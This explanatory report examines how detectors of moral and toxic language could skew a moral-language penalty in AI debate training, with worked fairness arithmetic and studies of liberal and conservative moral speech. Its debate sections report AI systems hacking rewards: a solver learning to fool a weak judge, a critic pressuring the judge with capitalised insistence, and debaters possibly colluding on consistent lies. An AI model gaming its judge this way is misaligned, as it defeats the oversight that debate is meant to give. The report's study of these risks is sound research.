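# Political and cultural skew in detectors of moral and toxic language, and what it means for AI debate

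## AI debate, moral-language penalties and how the detectors work

Detectors of moral and toxic language are programs that score a text for properties such as moral content, outrage or rudeness. Researchers use them on collections of speeches and posts too large for people to read, and websites use them to sort comments. Scores can differ between groups of speakers because the groups use different words, or because the program makes more mistakes on one group than on another. These differences matter more when the scores are used to train AI systems, which could happen in AI debate.

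AI debate is a method for training AI systems on questions that a person cannot easily check. Two systems argue for different answers, a judge picks the winner, and the verdict becomes the reward the systems learn from. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors.

### The debate game

The game begins when both debaters receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), so each debater learns to raise its own chance of winning. After training, the system can give its answer without the argument.

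Irving and colleagues illustrate AI debate with a choice of vacation. One debater, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice points out that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to think of passports, because each debater has a reason to look for flaws in the other's case. The method depends on the claim that, in such exchanges, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, honest argument is the best strategy. Irving and colleagues treat this claim as something to test for each kind of question and judge.

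A debate follows only one line of argument of the enormous number a question allows, which keeps it short enough for a person to judge. This depends on a strict rule that a debater wins by exposing a flaw in any one of the opponent's arguments, however many others the opponent has made. Irving and colleagues doubted that people would always apply it. Suppose Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading. Bob should lose, but the judge may still believe the emotional point and decide in his favor.

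Researchers have since tested debate in experiments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people, in which reading a debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% on questions about little-known science and technology. AI judges showed no comparable gain in most settings and sometimes got worse. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate in training. (RLAIF is training on rewards from an AI judge, and reward hacking means raising the judge's score without doing the task better.) One copy of a Google Gemini model solved mathematics problems, another copy attacked the solutions, and a weaker model judged. The solver soon learned to fool the judge when there was no critic, but adding the critic kept the judge reliable for much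 longer.

In a 2026 post, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe a critic whose critiques were full of bold type and capital letters and insisted that the judge reject the solution for its "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". If training produces that tone in debates about algebra, it could well produce moralizing language in debates about immigration.

### What a moral-language penalty would do

A moral-language penalty is one possible response. It subtracts from a debater's reward an amount proportional to how moralized a detector finds its speech:

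R = W − λM

W is the reward from the judge, M is the detector's score for the debater's statements, and λ (lambda) is a weight the designers choose. At λ = 0, there is no penalty and the debate is an ordinary one. As λ rises, a moralized phrase has to increase W by more to offset the penalty.

The penalty exists because moral wording may sway a judge without bearing on which answer is true. There is fair evidence that style can have this effect. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In some debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case designed to stick. Together, these devices shifted verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. The study did not test moral language,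 so its effect on debate judges has to be inferred from other research. *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being* (2024) cites earlier research finding that each moral-emotional word in a political post on Twitter raises the chance of a repost by 20%, but reposting is very different from judging a debate.

Training can also push a model toward a moralizing style without anyone intending it. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), language models practiced moral argument and learned from rewards they assigned themselves. The reward favored words of necessity, such as "must", more than any other stylistic feature analyzed, and the models' answers shifted from exploring dilemmas to giving verdicts.

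The parts needed for a moral-language penalty already exist. Kenton and colleagues reduced debaters' reward in proportion to how far they exceeded a word limit, because critics without a limit wore the judge down with long arguments. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) describes a reward with the same form as the equation above but the opposite sign. A language model scores a player's moral reasoning from 0 to 4, and the reward adds half that score to the player's winnings in a simple cooperation game.

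The word limit kept the training stable, but Kenton and colleagues report that it also stopped the critic from making some arguments with enough nuance and clarity. A limit on moral wording could do the same, and on a question such as whether a policy is unjust, the moral wording may be the argument. Calm debates are also not obviously easier to judge well. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) raised the idea of restricting debaters to calm, factual statements if people judge those better, but noted that the opposite could be true. This idea is the closest precedent for the penalty. The 2018 proposal had already mentioned an experiment in which strong negative emotion made people less likely to judge an argument by whether they agreed with its conclusion.

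The penalty also has two technical problems. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that rewards and penalties meant to keep a debater accurate can fail when the debater gains more from some other aim, and a moral-language penalty with a small λ could fail in the same way. Subtracting the penalty also gives up the strict opposition on which debate relies. If the judge's rewards to the two sides always add up to 1, the totals after the penalty add up to 1 − λ(M₁ + M₂), so both debaters can gain by toning down together, which is partly the aim. Irving and colleagues rejected a related change, a bonus for both sides when both are honest, because the two could collude on lies that sound consistent. A designer could restore the opposition by penalizing each debater for the amount by which its score exceeds the other's and adding the same sum to the other's reward.

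### Moral language, moral outrage and toxicity

The language a penalty removes depends on what its detector measures. Moral language is wording that presents something as right or wrong, whatever its tone. Moral outrage is anger or disgust at a perceived wrong, usually with blame or a call for punishment. Toxicity, as defined for the widely used Perspective tool, is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable wording that is likely to make people leave a discussion.

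In a debate about whether a water company should pay for new pipes after lead got into a town's supply, a debater could use moral language calmly: "The company had a duty to protect the families it serves, so it is only fair that it pays." A detector of moral outrage should flag an angrier version, such as "It is sickening that the company let children drink lead for three years, and its directors must answer for it." A toxicity detector should flag "Only an idiot could read that water report and still side with the company," even though it makes no moral claim.

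The second version fits the definition of moral outrage that Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) gave to the people who labeled tweets for *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*. Under that definition, a person responds to a perceived violation of their morals with emotions such as anger, disgust and contempt, and with a reaction such as blaming someone or wanting to punish them. The calm sentence about duty has none of the emotion. Outrage is also narrower than negativity. When Brady and colleagues ran their outrage detector and a negative sentiment detector over 26,000 tweets, the two agreed in only 29% of cases.

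Moral language, outrage and rudeness overlap in real text. Outrage nearly always carries moral language and is often rude. For example, one tweet that the outrage detector marked calls its target worthless, greedy and a corrupt liar. But moral language can also be calm, so designers who use a moral-language detector to stop debaters from browbeating the judge will also penalize orderly arguments from duty and fairness.

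### The five moral foundations

Many detectors of moral language are based on moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into five kinds: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (some authors call the first harm and the last sanctity). Each has a positive side, or virtue, and a negative side, or vice. Someone arguing against the water company could draw on any of these by arguing that it hurt children (care), left others to pay for its mistake (fairness), betrayed the town that built it (loyalty), defied the regulator (authority) or polluted something that should be clean (purity).

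The individualizing foundations, care and fairness, concern the rights and well-being of individuals. The binding foundations, loyalty, authority and purity, concern the norms that hold a group together. *Moral-Language Use by U.S. Political Elites* (Wang and Inbar, 2020) summarizes surveys in which liberals endorse the individualizing foundations somewhat more than conservatives do, and conservatives endorse the binding foundations much more than liberals do. If their speech follows their survey answers, a detector that picks up some foundations better than others could treat the two groups differently.

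According to moral foundations theory, all five foundations exist in every society. Hopp, Fisher and colleagues (2021), in *The Extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD)*, add that the foundations' relative importance varies with upbringing and surroundings. They conclude that there is probably no single correct answer to whether a given word is moral, which anyone building a detector still has to decide.

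### Four ways to score one sentence

Four types of detector are in common use. The following sentence illustrates how they differ: "The company poisoned the children who drank its water, and it just looked away." Its scores below are invented to show the steps.

The oldest method is the word list. Researchers list words or word stems for each foundation, and a program counts how often they occur. Suppose the fairness list contains the stem "just*", where the asterisk stands for any ending, and the care list contains "harm*" and "cruel*". The program matches one of the fourteen words, "just", and reports a fairness score of about 7%. But "just" here means "merely", and nothing on the care list matches the poisoning. Replacing the stem with "justice" would remove the false match, but the program would then find nothing in the sentence. Wang and Inbar give a similar example from another kind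 of list, where "happ*", meant for "happy", also matches "happened". Word lists work even less well on short texts, most of which contain no listed word.

Hopp and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no list with weights. They gave news articles to a crowd of annotators, assigned each annotator one foundation per article, and asked them to highlight text that seemed to reflect it. A word's weight for a foundation is the share of times annotators assigned to that foundation highlighted the word when they saw it. If annotators assigned to care saw "kill" 500 times and highlighted it 400 times, its weight for care is 0.8. The dictionary holds 3,270 words, each with five weights, and a text's score for a foundation is the average weight of its words that appear in the dictionary. If "poisoned" had a weight of 0.6 for care and "children" 0.3, and no other word of the test sentence were in the dictionary,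 its care score would be 0.45. The poisoning now contributes to the score, but so does "children", which would also give some moral weight to a sentence about school timetables.

The second family measures similarity of meaning. A language model first places every word at a point in a space of many dimensions, so that words with related uses, such as "car" and "automobile", lie close together. Each point is a list of numbers, or vector. The distributed dictionary method, which Wang and Inbar applied to American politicians, needs only a handful of seed words for each side of each foundation:

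| Foundation | Seed words for virtue | Seed words for vice |
|---|---|---|
| Care | kindness, compassion, nurture, empathy | suffer, cruel, hurt, harm |
| Fairness | fairness, equality, justice, rights | cheat, fraud, unfair, injustice |
| Loyalty | loyal, solidarity, patriot, fidelity | betray, treason, disloyal, traitor |
| Authority | authority, obey, respect, tradition | subversion, disobey, disrespect, chaos |
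| Purity | purity, sanctity, sacred, wholesome | impurity, depravity, degradation, unnatural |

The program averages the vectors of the four seed words into one vector for the concept and combines the vectors of the words in the text into another. It then computes the cosine of the angle between the two, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher when the vectors are more alike. In a two-dimensional example, if the seed words for the vice side of care average to (1, 0) and the words of the test sentence combine to (0.3, 0.4), the cosine is 0.3 divided by 0.5, the length of the second vector, or 0.6. The sentence scores even though it contains none of the four seed words, because the vector for "poisoned" is close to those for "hurt" and "harm".

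This fixes the main weakness of lists, but the result depends heavily on the choice of seeds. "Tradition" stands for the virtue of authority and "equality" for that of fairness, and both words also have political associations. The method gives nearly every text some score, so a yes-or-no answer requires a cutoff. Like a simple word count, an average also ignores grammar, so "The company did not poison the children" scores much the same as "The company poisoned the children." This is a serious flaw in a debate, because the side defending the company can hardly deny the charge without repeating its words.

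The third kind of detector, a trained classifier, learns from labeled examples. Brady and colleagues began with 16,000 tweets about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the United States Supreme Court. Ten annotators, five liberal and five conservative, marked whether each tweet expressed outrage. The team then added 10,000 tweets about four other controversies, which expert annotators labeled. The program turns the words of a tweet into vectors and feeds them in order through a neural network. Training adjusts the numbers in the network until its output matches the labels as often as possible. Because the network processes the words in order, it can in principle learn how "not" changes the meaning of the words that follow.

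A classifier of this kind might score the test sentence 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, which counts as outrage at a cutoff of 0.5. That result is debatable, because the sentence names a wrong and lays blame but contains no word of anger or disgust. A network trained on tweets where accusation and fury occurred together may give accusation alone a high outrage score. The labels could also inflate the score. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked people on Twitter how outraged they had been when posting, and found that observers read more outrage into the posts than the writers reported.

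The newest detectors are general-purpose language models that work from a written definition, without a word list or training on labeled examples of the property. The user supplies the definition, a scale and the text, and the model returns a number. Using the definition of moral language above and a scale from 0 to 4, a model might give the test sentence a 3 because it plainly accuses the company of wrongdoing. Using the three-part definition of outrage, the same model might give it a 1 because it states no emotion. The definition replaces the seed words or labels used in other detectors, and a small change in its wording can change the score.

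*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) applies the method to persuasive rhetoric, which it defines as pushing the reader toward an answer by means other than plainly describing the evidence, such as flattery, threats or appeals to emotion. Three language models rated explanations from 1 to 5, and their scores for 41 persuasion techniques agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.94. But these scores were averages over many texts for each technique, and averages agree more easily than ratings of single sentences. The three raters may also share the same habits, since all are language models. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, nobody had compared the model's moral-reasoning scores with human judgments before the scores were used in the reward.

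### False positives

Any of these detectors can mark a text as having a property it lacks. The false positive rate is the share of texts without the property that the detector marks this way. If 1,000 debate speeches contain no outrage and an outrage detector marks 80 of them, the rate is 8%.

The false positive rate differs from the share of marks that are wrong, which can be far higher. Suppose there are also 50 speeches that do express outrage, and the detector catches 40 of them. Two thirds of the 120 speeches it has marked are then mistakes, although the false positive rate is still 8%. A stricter cutoff lowers that rate but misses more real cases. A penalty that uses the raw score has no cutoff, so the same fault appears as scores that are too high for speech without the property.

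A single error rate for all speakers can hide differences between groups. If the 1,000 speeches without outrage come equally from two groups, the 80 mistakes could be split 20 and 60, giving error rates of 4% and 12%. The second group would then lose reward three times as often for outrage it never expressed.

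## How a penalty could favor one side: the arithmetic

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the detector gives a yes-or-no answer for each passage of a debate. The reward under a moral-language penalty is then

r = w − λs

Here w is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, s is the share of the debater's passages that the detector flags, and λ is the weight of the penalty, as before. The penalty can change which style of argument scores best only if the detector flags some styles more than others.

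### Two ways to reach the same flag rate

A style's flag rate depends on three quantities: the share of its passages that are truly moralized (p), the share of those that the detector catches (the true positive rate, or TPR), and the share of the other passages that it flags by mistake (the false positive rate, or FPR).

flag rate = p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR

In this example with invented numbers, a detector catches 80% of moralized passages in every style. In style B, 30% of passages are moralized, and the detector wrongly flags 10% of the rest, so the flag rate is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 31%. Style A has a flag rate of 45%. The gap could be an error difference, where the detector wrongly flags more of style A's other passages, or a usage difference, where more of its passages are moralized.

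| | Truly moralized | False positive rate | Correct flags per 1,000 passages | Mistaken flags per 1,000 passages | Flag rate | Penalty at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style B | 30% | 10% | 240 | 70 | 31% | 0.062 |
| Style A, error difference | 30% | 30% | 240 | 210 | 45% | 0.090 |
| Style A, usage difference | 50% | 10% | 400 | 50 | 45% | 0.090 |

Either way, style A loses 0.028 more reward per debate. When the two styles meet, A has to win 51.4% of the debates to earn as much as B earns from winning 48.6%. This handicap is small compared with the 8.6 points by which rhetorical devices moved verdicts in Liu and colleagues' experiment. A moralizing style that moved the judge that much would still increase a debater's reward at this λ. A larger λ would remove that advantage but raise the handicap in proportion. The zero-sum version of the penalty doubles the gap between the two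 sides to 0.056, because B gains the reward that A loses.

Real cases will usually mix the two causes. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a general formula for separating them. Applied to flag rates, it is

gap = p_A(TPR_A − TPR_B) + (1 − p_A)(FPR_A − FPR_B) + (p_A − p_B)(TPR_B − FPR_B)

The error difference consists of the terms that compare TPRs and FPRs, and the usage difference is the term that compares p_A with p_B. If 40% of A's passages were moralized and the detector's false positive rate for A were about 22%, it would again flag 45% of A's passages. Errors would then account for 7 points of the 14-point gap and usage for the other 7.

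A designer who knows only that the flag rates are 45% and 31% cannot tell which case is real, since many combinations of p, TPR and FPR give the same flag rates. Someone has to read passages in each style, including ones the detector did not flag, and label them by hand. In the example, they would find that 47% of the flags on style A are mistakes if the cause is an error difference, and 11% if it is a usage difference.

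Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, show how much flag rates can mislead. They compared a classifier's output with expert labels of the values, such as security or concern for others, expressed in 14,569 sentences from news articles and party manifestos. In the expert labels, the love of novelty and excitement was 4.8 percentage points more common in manifestos. The classifier's output showed a difference of 8.5 points when tuned in the usual way, and a language model prompted with labeled examples flagged the value more often in news. A standard correction that assumes the same error rates in every group made the estimates worse, inflating differences between the two kinds of text up to 3.9-fold. Corrections based on labeled documents from each group worked better for comparisons between languages. About 20 documents per group were enough to improve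 on uncorrected counts for the clearest differences.

Hand labels can't fully settle which sentences are moralized, because people disagree about what counts. In the same data, 86% of the Hebrew sentences were labeled as carrying a value, compared with 30% of the English ones. A separate team labeled each language, so part of that gap may come from differences between the labelers.

### Equal flag rates or equal error rates

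If p differs between the two styles, no useful detector can both flag them equally often and make mistakes on them equally often, though each seems a natural thing to ask of a fair detector. With equal error rates, the gap in flag rates is (p_A − p_B)(TPR − FPR). This is zero only if TPR equals FPR, meaning the detector flags moralized passages no more often than others.

In the usage case, even removing every false positive would not bring style A's flag rate down to 31%, because correct flags alone come to 40%. The detector would have to miss almost half of A's moralized passages while still catching 80% of B's. A perfect detector would also fail the test, since it would flag 50% of A and 30% of B. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves more generally that when groups differ in this way, equal flag rates force errors on at least one of them. Here the overall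 error rates for A and B must add up to at least 20 percentage points, the gap between 50% and 30%.

Matsui Smola and Smola trace this dispute to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and found that the definitions conflicted. It returned in 2016 over COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants in US courts are to reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program labeled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. COMPAS's developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score reoffended equally often whatever their race. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a score can meet both standards only if it predicts perfectly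 or the groups reoffend at the same rate.

For a penalty, calibration means that a flag is equally likely to be correct in either style. Equal error rates do not deliver this. In the usage case, 89% of the flags on style A are correct but only 77% of those on style B. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses an identity that Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017, which ties these quantities together. With PPV for the share of flags that are correct, it can be written as

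FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The detector's false positive rate on style A would have to rise from 10% to 23% for its flags on A to be correct as often as its flags on B, assuming the true positive rate stayed at 80%. It would then flag 52% of the text in style A.

So when two groups use a kind of language at different rates, a detector's error rates can differ between them too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example with a calibrated score and two groups, where 50% of the first group and 30% of the second have the property. At every shared cutoff, the first group has the higher false positive rate. Yeste and Rosso found a similar pattern in their classifier. The more a value was concentrated in manifestos, the more often the classifier wrongly detected it in manifesto sentences that lacked it. If the same happens with moral language, calm speakers will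 be wrongly penalized more often when they belong to the side that moralizes more.

The best argument for equal error rates, which Kleinberg and colleagues point out, is that people who lack the property being predicted have done nothing to deserve a higher score than their counterparts in another group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that which error matters most depends on the decision. For a screening test that only triggers a second look, missed cases may matter most, but for detention false positives do, because each is a person held without cause. A penalty on reward is far milder than detention, but it also takes effect without a second look. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), however, argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness and explains why they conflict with calibration.

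Equal flag rates can be checked without deciding which passages are truly moralized, which helps if the labelers lean to one side. They also suit the purpose of a debate, which is to reward the true answer. How much an argument moralizes is poor evidence of whether its answer is true, so on this view a handicap of 0.028 is a distortion whatever its cause.

Others would say that penalizing a true usage difference is not bias. Research on misinformation makes a strong case of this kind. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) argues that an unbiased policy will punish one political group more if that group shares more misinformation. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) tested whether slanted fact-checkers could explain such a gap. It used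 data from Community Notes, a program on X that counts a note as helpful only if users who usually disagree with each other endorse it. Among the 19,569 notes rated helpful, 2.3 times as many were on posts by Republicans as on posts by Democrats, although Democrats posted more overall.

The argument works for misinformation because falsehood is what the policy is meant to stop. Moral wording, however, is at most a sign that a debater may be swaying the judge improperly. A side that is penalized more because it browbeats the judge more often has little reason to object, but a side that is penalized more because it makes more calm appeals to duty has good reason to, unless someone shows that such appeals make judges less accurate.

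Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of fairness tests can guarantee that a program treats two groups alike when the groups' data differ. For example, a detector could have equal error rates for liberal and conservative arguments overall and still wrongly flag one side more often on immigration and the other more often on taxes.

### Which words count as moral

The value of p depends on what the designer counts as moral language, although this section has so far treated it as a fact about a style. The available dictionaries differ a great deal. *Moral Mimicry* (Simmons, 2022) used three of them: one with 324 word stems, one with 2,014 words, and Hopp and colleagues' weighted dictionary, which is larger still.

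Suppose two debaters each moralize in 30% of their passages. One appeals only to care and fairness, while the other makes half its appeals to those two foundations and half to loyalty, authority and purity. Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that the detector catches 80% of appeals to care and fairness but only 40% of the others, with a false positive rate of 10%. It will flag 31% of the first debater's passages and 25% of the second's, so at λ = 0.2 the first debater loses 0.012 more reward. If moral language covers all five foundations, this is an error difference, because the detector misses appeals it should catch. If the designer defines moral language as care and fairness only, the same gap reflects a difference between the speakers, because the missed passages no longer count as moral language and the first debater uses more of what the penalty targets.

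Word lists may not measure the five foundations equally well. *MFTCXplain* (2025), a test set for moral reasoning in language models, cites research in which the link between people's moral concerns and their use of listed words varied by foundation.

Ordinary political vocabulary can also trigger a detector. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) lists two-word phrases that one party in the US Congress uses much more than the other, such as "affordable care", "gun violence" and "voting rights" for Democrats, and "national defense", "job creators" and "religious freedom" for Republicans. "Rights" is a seed word for fairness in the distributed dictionary method, but "defense" is not a seed word for anything. A list that included "care" would match the name of a health policy. Debaters can hardly avoid these phrases because they name the subject under dispute.

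### The cost of rewording

Debaters in training adapt to the penalty, and some arguments lose less persuasiveness than others when reworded. Suppose two debaters both match style B, so the detector flags 31% of each debater's passages and makes the same mistakes on both. If either debater restates all its moralized passages in neutral terms, its flag rate falls to the false positive rate of 10%, which raises its reward by 0.042 at λ = 0.2. Rewording is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the debater's chance of winning by less than 4.2 percentage points.

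In the debate about lead in a town's water, one debater says it is cruel to leave families with the old pipes. It can replace "cruel" with the number of children who have raised lead levels, and might lose only 1 point by doing so. The other says the company betrayed the town that built it. Little of that argument is left without the betrayal, so this debater might lose 6 points by rewording. Only the first debater rewords. Counting both the penalty and the lost wins, the second is now 0.032 worse off than the first, a larger gap than in the example of styles A and B, although the detector treated the two identically. An auditor checking after training would see flag rates of 10% and 31% with equal error rates, and would probably attribute the gap to a usage difference.

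*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies unequal burdens of this kind in a formal model. An institution publishes a rule for accepting candidates, who can then spend money or effort to look better under it, as students do with test preparation. If the same improvement always takes more money or effort for one group, the rule that serves the institution best still rejects some qualified members of that group and accepts some unqualified members of the other. The model fits debate only partly, because the institution regards the candidates' changes as a distortion, whereas the designer of a penalty wants debaters to reword. But in both cases, the side that finds it harder to adapt does worse.

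Fixing the detector's error rates would not necessarily help. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (Keswani and Celis, 2022) shows that the usual statistical fairness constraints do not guarantee a smaller gap between groups in the effort of adapting. It names content moderation as one setting where this problem arises.

An AI debater can easily rewrite an argument, so the remaining drawback is whatever the argument loses in the process. *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024) found that models asked simply to paraphrase a text tend to make it less persuasive. *Exploring LLMs' Ability to Spontaneously and Conditionally Modify Moral Expressions* (Greco, La Cava and colleagues, 2025) found that how much models change a text's moral content depends on the task and the prompt.

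### When the speakers are AI models

Many findings about skewed detectors come from text by human speakers, and not all of them apply to AI debaters. The clearest exception is dialect. Audits have found high false positive rates on African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English spoken by many African Americans and some other people, but AI models seldom write it unprompted. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) sent GPT-3.5 about 50 messages in each of ten varieties of English. Its replies kept 78% of the distinctive features of Standard American English and 3% of those of AAE.

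That model is now old, but more recent work has found a similar pattern. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, found that current models prefer American to British forms unless the prompt says otherwise, and sometimes even when it does. In 21 public datasets used in the later stages of model training, 76% of the words that differ between the two varieties were in their American form. They did not study AAE. Dialect could still matter when a debater quotes a witness, or when the same detector scores human debaters.

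Identity terms, words that name a social group such as "Muslim" or "Black", are different because the debate question calls for them, whoever is speaking. A debate about voting rules in the American South will mention Black voters, and the side that alleges discrimination will probably mention them more. A detector that overflags identity terms would then penalize that side more.

AI models also seem to adopt the moral vocabulary of the position they are asked to take. Simmons gave four language models 3,000 short scenarios and asked each to explain, as a liberal or as a conservative, why the action was moral or immoral. Liberal prompts generally produced more words of care and fairness, and conservative prompts more words of loyalty, authority and purity. Of 60 comparisons across models, foundations and dictionaries, 11 went the other way, each by less than one percentage point. The models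 dated from 2022 or earlier, and the prompts named a political identity, which a debate doesn't have to do. A debater assigned the conservative answer on immigration might make an economic argument instead of using conservative moral vocabulary.

Models may also exaggerate the differences between real people. In *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025), most of the models overstated how strongly Republicans endorse loyalty and authority in a moral questionnaire, and did so more than people making the same predictions. The study tested questionnaire answers rather than speeches, but a debater that drew on the same stereotype would produce a larger difference in word use between the two sides than human speakers do. Moral language may also be more common in AI arguments generally. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) cites a finding that language models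 engage more deeply with moral language than human writers do.

A website that wrongly removes a post treats the person who wrote it unfairly, but a penalty on AI debaters could instead distort the system's answers. In self-play, two copies of one model argue against each other, and neither has political views to discriminate against. But each debater also chooses the answer it will defend, and Irving and colleagues intended the trained system to give its answer without a debate. Suppose judges favor one answer by 51% to 49%, and defending it requires style A. At λ = 0.2, its average reward is 0.420, against 0.428 for the other answer, so training would push the system toward the answer that judges find less convincing. If judges split 60% to 40%, the penalty would be too small to change which answer earns more reward. The risk is greatest on closely contested questions, which include many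 political ones.

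## Studies of political speech: do liberals and conservatives use different moral words?

The best-known account of how American liberals and conservatives differ morally is that liberals stress care and fairness more, while conservatives stress the binding foundations more. The evidence for this comes mostly from questionnaires, and it is weaker in studies of speeches and posts.

### From questionnaires to sermons

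Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, asked 1,613 visitors to a research website how relevant fifteen considerations were to their judgments of right and wrong. One of the fairness items was whether someone was denied their rights. The items avoided party issues such as gun rights, so that people would not answer as they thought a liberal or a conservative should. The more conservative respondents were, the lower they rated care and fairness and the higher they rated loyalty, authority and purity. This pattern held for both British and American respondents. People of all political views rated care and fairness as very relevant, so the differences were of degree.

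Graham and colleagues describe such ratings as people's theories about what matters in their own moral judgment. In another of their studies, which had partly different results, more than 6,000 volunteers said how much money they would need to do things like kick a dog in the head or renounce their citizenship. As expected, conservatives asked for more than liberals to violate loyalty, authority and purity. But after adjustment for age, gender, education and religious attendance, they were also slightly more reluctant than liberals to violate care and fairness.

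To study what people say, the team first tried speeches from party conventions. They switched to sermons because the speeches contained so many policy proposals and appeals to centrist voters that simple word counts could not isolate distinctive moral content. This matters for AI debate because a debate about policy resembles the convention speeches more than the sermons.

Researchers collected 69 sermons from Unitarian churches (177,629 words) and 34 from Southern Baptist churches (136,706 words). These were the most liberal and most conservative of the major denominations they considered. A program counted how often 295 words and word stems occurred. Raters then read the most influential words in context and scored each use 1 if the speaker supported the moral foundation associated with the word, −1 if the speaker rejected it, and 0 if the use was unclear or irrelevant.

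| Foundation | Unitarian: listed words per 10,000 | Baptist: listed words per 10,000 | Unitarian: average rating in context | Baptist: average rating in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 44 | 26 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Fairness | 22 | 10 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| Loyalty | 52 | 22 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Authority | 46 | 98 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Purity | 25 | 64 | 0.54 | 0.74 |

The raw counts fit the theory for four foundations but not for loyalty, where the Unitarians used more than twice as many listed words. Raters who did not know which church a passage came from judged 3,281 uses of 23 words, and their ratings reversed the loyalty result. Unitarian preachers said "group", "nation" and "individual" more often, but often to praise independence or question solidarity with one's own group.

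The correction supports the theory, but it would make little difference to a moral-language penalty. One Unitarian preacher told the congregation not to let any church or government authority decide what they believed. That passage rejects authority as a foundation but is still moral advice, so both a word list and a perfect detector of moral language would flag it. The raw counts are therefore the better guide to a penalty's effect. They total about 189 moral words per 10,000 for the Unitarians and 220 for the Baptists. A penalty on all five foundations would fall about a sixth more heavily on the Baptists, while a penalty on only care and fairness would fall nearly twice as heavily on the Unitarians.

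The counts also depend on when the preachers spoke. More than 80% of the sermons dated from 2003 to 2006, and most of the 78 Unitarian uses of "war" referred to the war in Iraq. None of the 18 Baptist uses did, and most of them described a war between heaven and hell. Part of the gap in care words therefore came from a difference in subject, and the gap might have been different in a year without a contested war.

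Two denominations are also weak evidence for a claim about liberals and conservatives. *Natural Language Analyses Reveal Religious Niches in 24,479 American Sermons* covers 4,925 churches in six denominations. Most of the variation in moral foundations, values and emotional tone was between individual churches rather than between denominations, but denominations still differed in how much they endorsed liberal or conservative values.

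### Citizens and members of Congress

The expected pattern appears fairly clearly among ordinary Americans. *Moral Discourse in the Twitterverse* (Sterling and Jost, 2018) analyzed 11 million tweets by nearly 25,000 US residents. Liberals expressed concern with fairness more often, and conservatives expressed more concern with loyalty, authority and purity. The gaps in loyalty and authority were wider among politically sophisticated people (roughly, those who know more about politics and have more practice forming views about it). The results for care were mixed, with liberals using more language about harm among the least sophisticated users and conservatives using more among the most sophisticated.

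Kraft's *Measuring Morality in Political Attitude Expression* used a large 2012 election survey rather than tweets, which come from people who chose to post. Respondents said in their own words what they liked and disliked about the parties and candidates, without being asked about morality. Liberals were about 8 percentage points more likely than conservatives to mention care, and the same was true of fairness. Conservatives put somewhat more emphasis on loyalty, but the two groups did not differ significantly on authority. Only 3.6% of respondents mentioned purity, although liberals and conservatives differ sharply on it in questionnaires.

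Sterling and Jost studied 59,000 tweets by 388 members of Congress. Liberals again used more words about fairness and care, and conservatives used more about authority. Unexpectedly, liberals also used more words about loyalty and purity. A penalty based on the residents' tweets would therefore have been wrong for Congress on two of the five moral foundations.

In a 2012 blog post, *Which party owns which words?*, Jonathan Haidt, one of the founders of moral foundations theory, reported a quick check of the Congressional Record. Democrats used "compassion", "justice" and "equality" more, and Republicans used "sanctity" and "purity" more. Contrary to his prediction, Democrats also used "loyalty" and "patriotism" slightly more often. The parties did not differ in their use of "authority", which in a legislature often just means legal power.

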